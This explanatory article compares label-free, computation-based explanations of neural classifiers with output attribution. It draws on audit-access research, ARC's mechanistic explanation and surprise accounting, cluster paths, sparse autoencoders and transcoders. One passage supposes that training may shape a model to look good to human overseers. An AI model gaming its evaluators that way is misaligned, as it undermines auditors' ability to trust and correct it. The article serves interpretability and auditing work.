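# Explaining a classifier's computation without labels, compared with attributing its outputs

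## What an auditor can have: weights, activations, outputs and labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from examples, so there are no written rules to look up. There are two broad ways to explain what such a network does. A computation-based explanation describes what the network's internal numbers compute, without using labels or the model's outputs. An output-based attribution starts with one chosen output, such as the score for "cat", and credits it to parts of the input or the network.

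Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar but slightly different distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. They use "behavioural interpretability" for work that treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, and "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines activations and parameters in relation to the model's behaviour. Since behaviour means outputs, a mechanistic study may well use them, so a computation-based explanation is narrower than a mechanistic one.

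The distinction matters in practice when an auditor has to explain how a classifier trained elsewhere reaches its decisions and judge whether that is acceptable. The auditor often gets the model without its training data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which the auditor has a frozen model already in use and a held-out set of examples, but not the original training pipeline, and rarely any annotation of subgroups or biases. Outside auditors can have even less to work with. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) mentions small samples, missing input variables and cases with no individual records.

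The problem is well documented in medicine. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that, for 95.5% of devices, the summaries did not report the demographic characteristics of the patients in the tests. The regulator may have more information than the summaries contain, but a hospital reading them does not have that information.

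### Inside the classifier, and how much of it an auditor sees

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, very often max(0, ·), which turns a negative sum into zero. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every input. An activation is the value that an internal unit takes on a given input, so it changes with the input. For an input x, the last layer of a classifier with C classes produces the class scores f(x) = (f₁(x), …, f_C(x)). The predicted class is the c for which f_c(x) is largest, whether or not that class is correct. With two classes, a single score and a cut-off are enough.

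Vitry and colleagues split the network into two parts, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the input into activations at a middle layer and h turns those activations into class scores. An auditor who records only g(x) for a thousand photographs has a thousand lists of activations but no predictions.

An auditor's access determines whether they can record g(x). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (how fast an output changes as some other number changes) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies anywhere in between. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability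 and Back* (2024) instead places source code and the training procedure under white-box access, but typically not the training data. An agreement that promises "white-box access" may therefore leave unclear which files the auditor will receive, though under either definition it would typically not include the training data.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a finer scale of access: the prediction alone, then the raw class score, then the last hidden layer, and so on back towards the input. They trained small networks as auditors at each level, varying the number of queries and the amount of computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, and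 the early hidden layers helped most in that task. The experiments were simulations on small classifiers, and the group comparison used synthetic data, so the ordering is more informative than any particular amount.

### What "label" can mean

A ground-truth label is the correct class of an input, as determined by the world or by annotators rather than by the model. It can be expensive to get, or unavailable at the time. The predicted class takes one run of the model. Papers often call this a label too; Vitry and colleagues write "predicted label". So "the method needs labels" can mean that it needs ground-truth labels, or that it needs only predicted classes, which can be much easier to get.

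A concept label records that an input contains some feature, such as stripes or a watermark, and does not directly indicate the class. A group label marks a subgroup or a suspected shortcut attribute, such as the background of a bird photograph. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but does not define it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of the lungs. In their own experiments, every image has a class label and a "confounder label", which is 1 if the tag or other artefact is present and 0 if it is absent.

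The same annotation can serve as a concept label or a group label. "Watermark present" is a concept label when the auditor is looking for a unit that responds to watermarks, and a group label when the auditor compares error rates with and without them. Either way, the auditor must think of the attribute beforehand and someone must supply the labels. Delzer and Bender note that group labels are rarely available in practice. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) adds that group labels require expert knowledge and laborious annotation, and that they miss subtle cases such as reliance on certain pixels.

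Group labels do not bring ground-truth labels with them. The fairness measure that Goyal and colleagues estimate is the gap between a classifier's average prediction for one group and its average prediction for the other:

gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here A records group membership. The formula contains the model's outputs and the group label, and the correct class appears nowhere in it.

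People also use "ground truth" to mean a true explanation against which they could check a proposed one, rather than a class or an annotation of the input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two senses of it. The first is which features are responsible for the class, given how the data arose. The second is which features influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong ones. Only the second bears on faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. For example, an explanation that points to the copyright tag is faithful to the horse classifier, even though the tag isn't what makes the image a picture of a horse.

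Outside artificial test cases, a true explanation is very hard to obtain. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several standard attribution methods explain the same prediction of diabetes differently. One method counts the patient's body mass index against the diagnosis, and another counts it in favour. The patient's medical record can't show which is right, because the methods disagree about how the model reached its prediction.

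### What "label-free" leaves out

A paper with "label-free" in its title may do without one kind of label and still depend on others. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) does without concept labels. A concept bottleneck model is a network that computes a layer of human-readable concepts and then uses them to predict a class. Earlier versions needed annotated examples of each concept.

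Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "label-free" in the same sense and reserve "unsupervised" for the step from concepts to classes, which they derive without training. Their method also works without the correct classes for the images, but it needs the original classifier's predictions, because they train a small added network to reproduce that classifier's whole distribution of class probabilities.

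Vitry and colleagues lack group labels but need ground-truth labels. They use the ground-truth labels to sort the model's mistakes into false positives and false negatives, then to compute how the activations would have to change to bring the prediction closer to the correct class. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses a case where ground-truth labels are missing, because nobody can observe the correct classes of the radar echoes once the detector is in use. It aims to estimate the detector's error rate from the unlabelled echoes, the trained detector and the data from the training stage.

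*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses "label-free" in yet another sense. It studies networks that output a list of unnamed numbers, which can be used, for example, to group similar inputs. These networks have no score for a class such as "cat", so there is no correct or predicted class to choose for an explanation.

### What each kind of method needs

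Some methods in the table below need defining. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a named concept from activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a given computation. They commonly test this claim by ablation, which means replacing an internal value with zero, a mean or another fixed value and seeing what changes.

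An attribution method explains a single number, called the target, which is usually the score of one class. Crabbé and van der Schaar observe that people typically pick the correct class if they know it, and otherwise the class with the highest predicted probability. True labels are therefore optional in two of the rows.

| Kind of method | Weights | Activations | Inputs | Outputs | True labels | Concept or group labels |
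|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Clustering activations | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Sparse autoencoder | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Probe for a named concept | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Circuit search by ablation | often | yes, with the power to overwrite them | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attribution by changing the input | no | no | yes | yes | optional | no |
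| Attribution by gradients | yes | no | yes | yes | optional | no |
| Shortcut search from errors and gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gap between groups in average prediction | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Error rate | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

True labels, the model's predictions and access to its internals are separate requirements, and the rows combine them in almost every way. Computing an error rate requires true labels and predictions but no access to internals. Clustering requires only inputs and access to internals. The two attribution rows differ only in the access they require. Methods that perturb the input can treat the model as a black box, while gradient methods require its weights (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*).

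The table covers what it takes to produce a result, but choosing the settings and checking the result can also require outputs or labels. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group the activations at several layers into clusters and describe each input by the sequence of clusters it falls into. The clustering uses no outputs or class labels. But they choose the number of clusters partly by how well the sequences predict the network's outputs, and one of their quality measures needs class labels, because it is the share of images with the same sequence that belong to the most common class among them.

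### A network with three hidden units

A very small network can imitate an experiment by Kroeger and Bindschaedler. They took photographs of cats and dogs and, with 90% probability, inserted a red patch into each cat picture and a blue patch into each dog picture. A network trained on these reached 96.5% accuracy on test pictures with the same pattern. When they randomised the patch colours, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

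The small version has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The input s is 1 if the animal is cat-shaped, c is 1 if a red patch is present, and t is 1 if the animal is long-coated. Three hidden units receive one input each:

h1 = max(0, s)  
h2 = max(0, 3c)  
h3 = max(0, 5t)

The cat score is

z = h1 + h2 + 0·h3 − 2

and the prediction is "cat" when z is above 0, otherwise "dog". The numbers 1, 3 and 5 inside the hidden units are weights, as are the 1, 1 and 0 that multiply the hidden units in the score. The −2 is a constant, usually called a bias, which has nothing to do with unfairness. The values of h1, h2 and h3 on a particular animal are its activations. For long-coated animals (t = 1) there are four cases to work through.

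| Animal | s | c | h1 | h2 | h3 | z | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | cat |
| Dog with patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | cat |
| Cat without patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −1 | dog |
| Dog without patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2 | dog |

The score is 1 or 2 with the patch and −1 or −2 without it. Shape changes the score by 1, which never changes its sign, so the patch alone determines the decision. A short coat would not change any score because h3 has a weight of 0.

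This example uses no ground-truth labels. "Cat" and "dog" in the left-hand column are only shorthand for s = 1 and s = 0, and the arithmetic would be the same if nobody knew what the animals were. But working through the four cases does require reading the model's output, z, and the inputs came with names. A real photograph contains no number marked "red patch", so to connect a hidden unit with a red patch, an auditor has to either use concept labels or look at many pictures.

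## Why explaining the computation needs no ground-truth labels

A few lines of arithmetic explained the three-unit network, and nobody had to know which of the animals were really cats. The same holds for a large trained classifier. The argument has three premises:

1. The thing to explain is the function that the fixed weights compute on some distribution of inputs.
2. Ground-truth labels shaped the weights during training, but they play no part when the trained network processes an input.
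3. Anyone with access to the internals can check a claim about the computation against the network itself, by recomputing an activation, reconstructing it from the explanation, or overwriting it and seeing what follows.

If all three are true, nobody needs a true label to build the explanation or to check it.

### Explaining by training and explaining by weights

One explanation for why the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag is that many training pictures of horses carried the tag, so a network that responded to it made fewer mistakes. To give this explanation, an auditor needs the training pictures and their labels, which outsiders often can't get. Another explanation traces the tag's pixels through the weights to the horse score. For this, the auditor needs the weights and some pictures, but no labels.

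*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes "teleological" from "mechanistic" explanations of a model's predictions. In its example, a model predicts that a diamond in a vault will stay in view of the security cameras. The teleological explanation is that training pushed the model to match reality, and in reality the diamond stays where it is. The mechanistic explanation derives the prediction from the weights and the properties of the inputs, regardless of where the model came from. A simple model might treat objects as permanent by default, while a more complex one might simulate light reflecting off stable arrangements of atoms. The teleological explanation is the same for both, so it can't show an auditor which model they have.

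Christiano's reason for expecting a mechanistic explanation to be possible is that "the weights screen off the training process". In training, each step changes a weight w by a rule such as

w ← w − η · ∂L(f(x), y)/∂w

where y is the ground-truth label, L is a loss that measures how far the class scores are from y, and η is a small step size. Once training is over, the network computes f(x) = h(g(x)), and y appears nowhere. Labels can affect an activation only through the weights, and an auditor with white-box access already has those. Two networks with identical weights have identical activations on every input, even if one came out of training and somebody typed in the other by hand. The 1, 3 and 5 in the three-unit network were typed in by hand.

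Some facts about a network come from its data. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises this problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American political history rather than in its weights, so an explanation of the model has to take the pairing as given. Matolcsi worries that it's unclear where to stop, since someone could also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given and explain nothing. In a 2026 comment on the post, an ARC researcher replied that ARC now tries to explain everything about a purely computational system and takes as given only facts about the data, the simpler the better. For the horse classifier, the weights can show how the tag raises the horse score, but not why so many pictures of horses had the tag.

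### Checking a claim against the network

A class label would be poor evidence about what a hidden unit computes. For example, knowing that an animal is a cat doesn't help us determine whether h2 equals max(0, 3c).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a standard that needs no labels. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. One simple way to put a number on the mismatch is

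mismatch = E over x in D of Σᵢ ‖ sᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x) ‖²

where aᵢ(x) stands for the network's activations at hidden layer i and sᵢ(x) for the ones that the explanation predicts. The formula contains neither y nor the class scores.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* has a good example. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that ARC published as test cases for interpretability. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and has to output the position of the second-largest. It has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. By reading the weights, ARC's researchers found that two of the units, after rescaling, update approximately like this each time a new number x arrives:

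unit 2 ← max(0, unit 2 + unit 4)  
unit 4 ← max(0, x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest one raised the maximum. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

An auditor can run the real network on these numbers and see whether its activations are close to those in the table. They can also set unit 4 to zero just after the 5, which should make unit 2 equal 2 at the next step instead of 5. Neither check requires looking at the network's answer or working out the correct one.

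Training a sparse autoencoder needs no ground-truth labels because it compares the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations with the original activations. The original activations serve as the target, as labels do when training a classifier.

### How ARC scores an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to measure precisely how good an explanation is without checking whether the network is right. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts from the difficulty of proving things about networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts might interact, including ways that make no difference in practice, so its guarantees get weaker as the network grows. A heuristic explanation is instead a best guess, based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and it changes if more structure is found.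 For example, someone who knows of no pattern in the digits of π would guess that a tenth of them are zeros.

The score, which ARC calls surprise accounting, has two parts, both measured in bits. One part counts the coincidences that the explanation has to include. The other measures how surprising the behaviour still is once the explanation is known. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

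| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, an OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the leftover surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75). In the last row, the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE and no surprise is left. The score does not depend on whether TRUE is the correct answer to anything, so the explanation needs no true labels. But it is not strictly a computation-based explanation, because the behaviour it explains is an output.

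More recently ARC has put more weight on a second score, which compares an explanation with random sampling. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an estimator receives a network's weights and an explanation of their structure, and has to estimate the average output M(x) over random inputs. It may take as long as running the network about 1/ε² times, and its error has to satisfy

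(estimate − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, its answer must follow from the structure of the network, without any assumption that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Suppose an explanation suggests an average of 0, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, until someone supplied a structural reason to expect 1 on other inputs.

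An explanation could just contain the answer to a question about the network, so ARC's full version requires good estimates on average over randomly chosen questions. The explanations needn't be readable, and ARC expects that they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An auditor could use one to compute how often something happens but still couldn't describe in words how the classifier works.

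Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that the approach works for one type of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their MLPs had random weights and no training, so no labels were involved. The method runs no inputs through the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and estimates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and (at higher settings) how far they depart from a bell curve.

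A very simple version of this works for the three-unit network. If half of the animals are cat-shaped and half have a patch, the average of h1 is 0.5 and the average of h2 is 1.5, so the average cat score is 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 0. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, Wu and colleagues' best methods outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

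Explaining why a classifier is correct does require the true answers. ARC's researchers wanted to explain why the AlgZoo networks are accurate, which depends on which number is actually the second-largest. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, they derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, with a total surprise of around 40 bits. They needed no annotators because a simple rule determines the right answer for this task. No such rule exists for photographs of cats and dogs, so an auditor would need labels to explain why a classifier is accurate on them.

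### Shuffled labels and random labels

Shuffling the labels of a test set is a direct check on the second premise. Accuracy is

accuracy = (1/N) · (number of inputs whose predicted class equals y)

For the four long-coated animals in the earlier table, the predictions are cat, cat, dog, dog and the labels are cat, dog, cat, dog, so accuracy is 50%. Swapping the labels of the two middle animals raises accuracy to 100% but doesn't change h1, h2, h3 or z. Any explanation that uses only these numbers therefore stays the same.

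An auditor can test a tool advertised as label-free by running it once, shuffling the test labels, and running it again with the same random seed. If the explanation changes, the tool was using the labels.

Shuffling the training labels is harder to deal with, because training then produces different weights. For example, a network could be trained on photographs each labelled "cat" or "dog" by coin toss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without learning to generalise. Such a network still has weights and activations, and its layers still have to turn pixels into numbers that distinguish one training picture from another. We can describe all of this, but a full account of why the network assigns "cat" to certain pictures may be little more than a list of those pictures.

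The Alignment Research Center accepts that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. The 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post makes the same point about a function chosen at random, whose shortest description is a list of the output for each input. So the argument still holds, but it shows only that there is a computation to explain, not that the explanation will be short or interesting. True labels would not help explain this network, because the animals' real species had no influence on its training.

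### Inputs, names and scale

An explanation that needs no labels usually still needs inputs, and it depends on which inputs are chosen. Suppose that in an auditor's sample every cat-shaped animal has a red patch and no dog-shaped animal does. Then h2 is always 3 for the cats and 0 for the dogs, and the claim "unit 2 detects cat shape" passes every check, though one dog with a patch would refute it. If the sample contained no patches, h2 would always be 0 and the unit would look dead. Reading the weights would avoid both mistakes here, but only because this network's inputs are named.

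The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the distribution of real inputs has to come from data. Nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn about the inputs but not about the model, on the grounds that training may have optimised the model to look good to people, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. This seems a fair reply as far as labels go, because the samples can be unlabelled. But the auditor still has to find inputs that resemble those the classifier will receive in use.

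Explaining a classifier's computation needs no ground-truth labels, but it can need concept labels, which depend on human judgement. In the AlgZoo network the inputs were numbers, so a formula could describe the units. In an image classifier, the units need names such as "red patch". Software can supply these names, but it often relies on another model that learned from pictures with human captions.

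There may also be no good name for a concept the network uses, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

The most serious objection is about scale. The largest AlgZoo network that the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which its researchers spent substantial effort is the 432-parameter network with the running maximum, and they did not succeed in understanding it. They exploited the simple connections of five of its units, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's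 accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

Results on other networks are also mixed. *Low probability estimation*, an account of work by ARC's Jacob Hilton and colleagues, reports tests of methods for estimating the chance of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than naive sampling, but the best black-box methods did better still. AIcrowd is running a contest with ARC to improve on the methods for random networks. It says the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls trained networks "remarkably hard".

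*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, which Christiano puts at less than 50-50. This section's argument needs only something close to the first bet. An auditor of a large classifier should expect to explain only part of it, and having the true labels would not make the remaining units easier to interpret.

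Training may still matter for finding an explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. This makes "screening off" less useful in practice. The weights determine every activation, but an auditor who has only the finished weights may be unable to find structure that someone could have seen by watching training, which usually uses labels. The auditor can still test any claim about an activation by running the network.

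### Attribution usually needs no true labels either

The three premises apply to class scores as well as hidden layers. The same forward pass computes both the scores and the activations, and it doesn't use the label y. Since the predicted class can serve as the target, an auditor can find which pixels raised the cat score without knowing what the picture shows, and can check the result by changing those pixels and observing the score.

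Attribution doesn't need labelled data either, so this is not a reason to recommend computation-based explanation over it. The two differ in whether they use the model's outputs. An auditor who couldn't see the z column of the four-animal table could still establish that unit 2 responds to the patch and unit 3 to a long coat, but couldn't perform attribution without a score to divide among the inputs.

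## Explanations built from activations and weights alone

The three-unit network is small enough for an auditor to examine every unit. A real image classifier can have thousands of units in a layer, so the auditor needs to summarise what they compute. The auditor can group images whose activations are similar, trace activations back to pixels, rewrite activations as a short list of features, or follow the weights from one layer to the next. Researchers often describe these methods as label-free, and the main calculation usually doesn't use labels. But people tend to use labels and outputs when they choose the settings, select the images or check the result.

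### Grouping images by their activations

The cluster paths of Kroeger and Bindschaedler take three steps:

1. Run many images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each layer, sort the activations into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres so that each list of activations is as close as possible to its nearest centre.
3. For a new image, find the nearest centre at each layer and write down its number. An image nearest to centres 2, 5 and 1 at three successive layers has the path 2→5→1.

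The assumption is that two images with the same path go through the same intermediate concepts. The steps use no labels, and no outputs if every layer is hidden, but the choice of K and of layers does use such information. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tune K against the network's outputs by training a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the paths and taking the smallest K after which its predictions stop improving much. They start from the first hidden layer whose activations correlate with the separation of the classes, which requires some kind of class information. They also include the last layer, which holds the class scores.

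Kroeger and Bindschaedler's cat-and-dog test, with a red patch on most cats and a blue one on most dogs, shows how much the last layer adds. They recorded 10,000 images at four layers, which had 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. Of the 24 possible paths through these clusters, three covered 9,997 of the images.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
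| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed, about 80 to 90 of each |

The paths follow the colour of the patch rather than the animal. Only two images in the top row had a patch of any other colour, so at least 50 of the 52 cats there must have had a blue one.

The two lower paths are identical until the last layer. An auditor who left that layer out would have found only two groups, one of 4,578 images with blue patches and one of 5,419 images, at least 84% of which had red patches. The auditor could still have seen that the network separates blue patches from the rest, but would not have seen the 847 images with unusual colours as a separate group, because only the class scores distinguish them.

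The auditor also wouldn't have the right-hand side of the table. The counts of cats and dogs come from ground-truth labels, and the patch colours are concept labels, which Kroeger and Bindschaedler had because they inserted the patches themselves. Anyone else would have to look at images from each path and notice what they have in common, which is easy with a bright red square but could be very hard with a faint scanner artefact.

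The quality measure that needs class labels is called weighted purity:

purity = (1/N) · Σ over paths of (number of images in the path's most common class)

Purity was 0.96 on normal test images and 0.54 on those with random colours, almost the same as the classifier's accuracy (96.5% and 54%). We would expect this if most images on a path get the same prediction, so purity here reflects the classifier's accuracy as much as the quality of the explanation. Another measure, path agreement, is the share of layers at which an image and a slightly altered copy fall into the same cluster. It needs neither labels nor outputs. On a task with five hair colours, path agreement was 96% when the copies had random noise added, and the random forest matched 90% of the network's predictions.

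K-means also gives the most weight to the activations that vary most. If we ran it with two clusters on all eight kinds of animal in the three-unit network, it would separate long coats from short ones, because h3 varies between 0 and 5 while h2 varies only between 0 and 3. But coat length has no effect on the score. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as statistical correlations, not as causal evidence about particular neurons.

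### Crediting activations to pixels

Clusters show which images have similar activations but not which pixels produced those activations. An attribution method could identify the pixels, but it needs a single number as its target, and a hidden layer has many unnamed numbers.

Crabbé and van der Schaar get around this problem with an idea that also works for class scores. Instead of explaining one class, we could explain every class and add up the results, weighting each by the model's probability for that class. Many attribution methods are linear, which means that the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. For these methods, there is no need to explain the classes one by one, because explaining the weighted sum of the scores gives the same result. Crabbé and van der Schaar do the same with activations in place of probabilities. Their target is

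g_x(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · fⱼ(x′)

In this formula, f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, not the class scores. The image being explained, x, stays fixed while the attribution method varies x′. Units that are more active on x count for more, and inactive units contribute nothing.

For example, suppose that an input has two features, p and q, and that the layer has two units, which compute 2p and p + q. If p and q are both 1, both activations are 2, and the target is 2 · 2p′ + 2 · (p′ + q′) = 6p′ + 2q′. Compared with an input of zeros, p gets a score of 6 and q gets a score of 2. The scores add up to 8, which is also 2² + 2², the squared length of the list of activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this holds in general:

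Σᵢ bᵢ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

Here bᵢ is the score of input feature i, and b₀ is a constant baseline, such as the value of the target on a blank image. The result requires the underlying method to be linear and to have the same property for ordinary targets, meaning that its scores add up to the target minus a baseline. They call this property completeness.

The calculation uses no label or class score, but it produces one map for the whole layer, which can show where the relevant pixels are but not what the layer computes from them. Making a map for each unit doesn't necessarily help. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this on networks designed to represent different properties of an image in different units, and found that how well a network separated the properties seemed unrelated to how interpretable its maps were.

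They also extend methods that identify influential training examples instead of pixels. For the methods that need a training loss, they use one that doesn't require labels, such as the error in reconstructing an image. But all of these methods need the training images, which an outside auditor often doesn't have.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, use a different target. Their method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the value of the target and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the value among the units that contributed to it, keeping the total the same. The target is normally a class score. For networks that have no classes, they use the similarity between the network's representations of two views of an image, for example a photograph x and its mirror image x′:

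s = cos(g(x), g(x′)) = g(x) · g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

The resulting map shows which pixels of x make the two representations similar. It needs one adjustment. Doubling every activation in g(x) leaves the cosine unchanged, and for any function s with this property,

Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂s/∂aᵢ = 0

where the aᵢ are the activations. Since the method multiplies activations by gradients, the positive and negative scores would cancel out exactly. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this by treating the denominator as a constant.

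In a test on 30 images with six networks that had the same architecture but different kinds of training, the method's maps depended on the training objective. The method was also used to explain the similarity between a photograph and a caption in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A photograph of a koala had a similarity of 0.33 with a caption about a koala and 0.20 with a caption about a car, and more of the positive score fell on the animal with the koala caption. The photograph needs no label, but someone has to write the caption, so the auditor must already have a concept in mind.

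The totals are less exact in practice than in theory. When Nishankar and colleagues explained ordinary class scores on five newer architectures, the pixel scores added up to between 13% and 77% of the class score. Measuring whether a map falls on the right object requires annotated outlines or boxes around the objects.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To say what a layer computes, an auditor has to divide it into parts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that single units, often called neurons, are a poor choice of part, though an obvious one, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. Their example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

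The network may still distinguish cats from cars by combining neurons. For example, if a cat's face gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and the front of a car gives them (1, 0), we can identify the picture from the pair of activations but not from the first neuron alone.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations. It converts a list of activations a into a longer list of features z, and then converts the features back:

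z = φ(W_enc a)  
â = W_dec z

The function φ sets small values to zero, so most features are inactive on any one image. In the example, a dictionary with the entries (1, 1) and (1, 0) could describe each picture with one active feature. Training adjusts the two sets of weights to reduce

‖a − â‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct them perfectly by copying them, which would explain nothing. Training uses neither labels nor class scores.

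An autoencoder describes the content of one layer, but not how the network computes it from earlier layers. To describe that computation, researchers use a variant called a transcoder. A transcoder usually learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*), so it imitates one step of the computation using features that are easier to interpret.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained transcoders on vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Attention layers then move information between tokens, while MLPs process each token separately. An extra token collects information about the whole image for classification. Chen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLPs'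 results at that layer and all later ones:

zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)  
m̂ˡ = Σ over k ≤ l of W_decᵏ→ˡ zᵏ

Here xˡ is the input to the MLP at layer l, mˡ is the MLP's output, and m̂ˡ is the transcoder's estimate of that output. Training reduces the sum of ‖mˡ − m̂ˡ‖² over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The transcoder therefore learns from the MLP outputs, not from the class scores. Chen and colleagues trained on 250 million tokens from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the loss does not use the labels.

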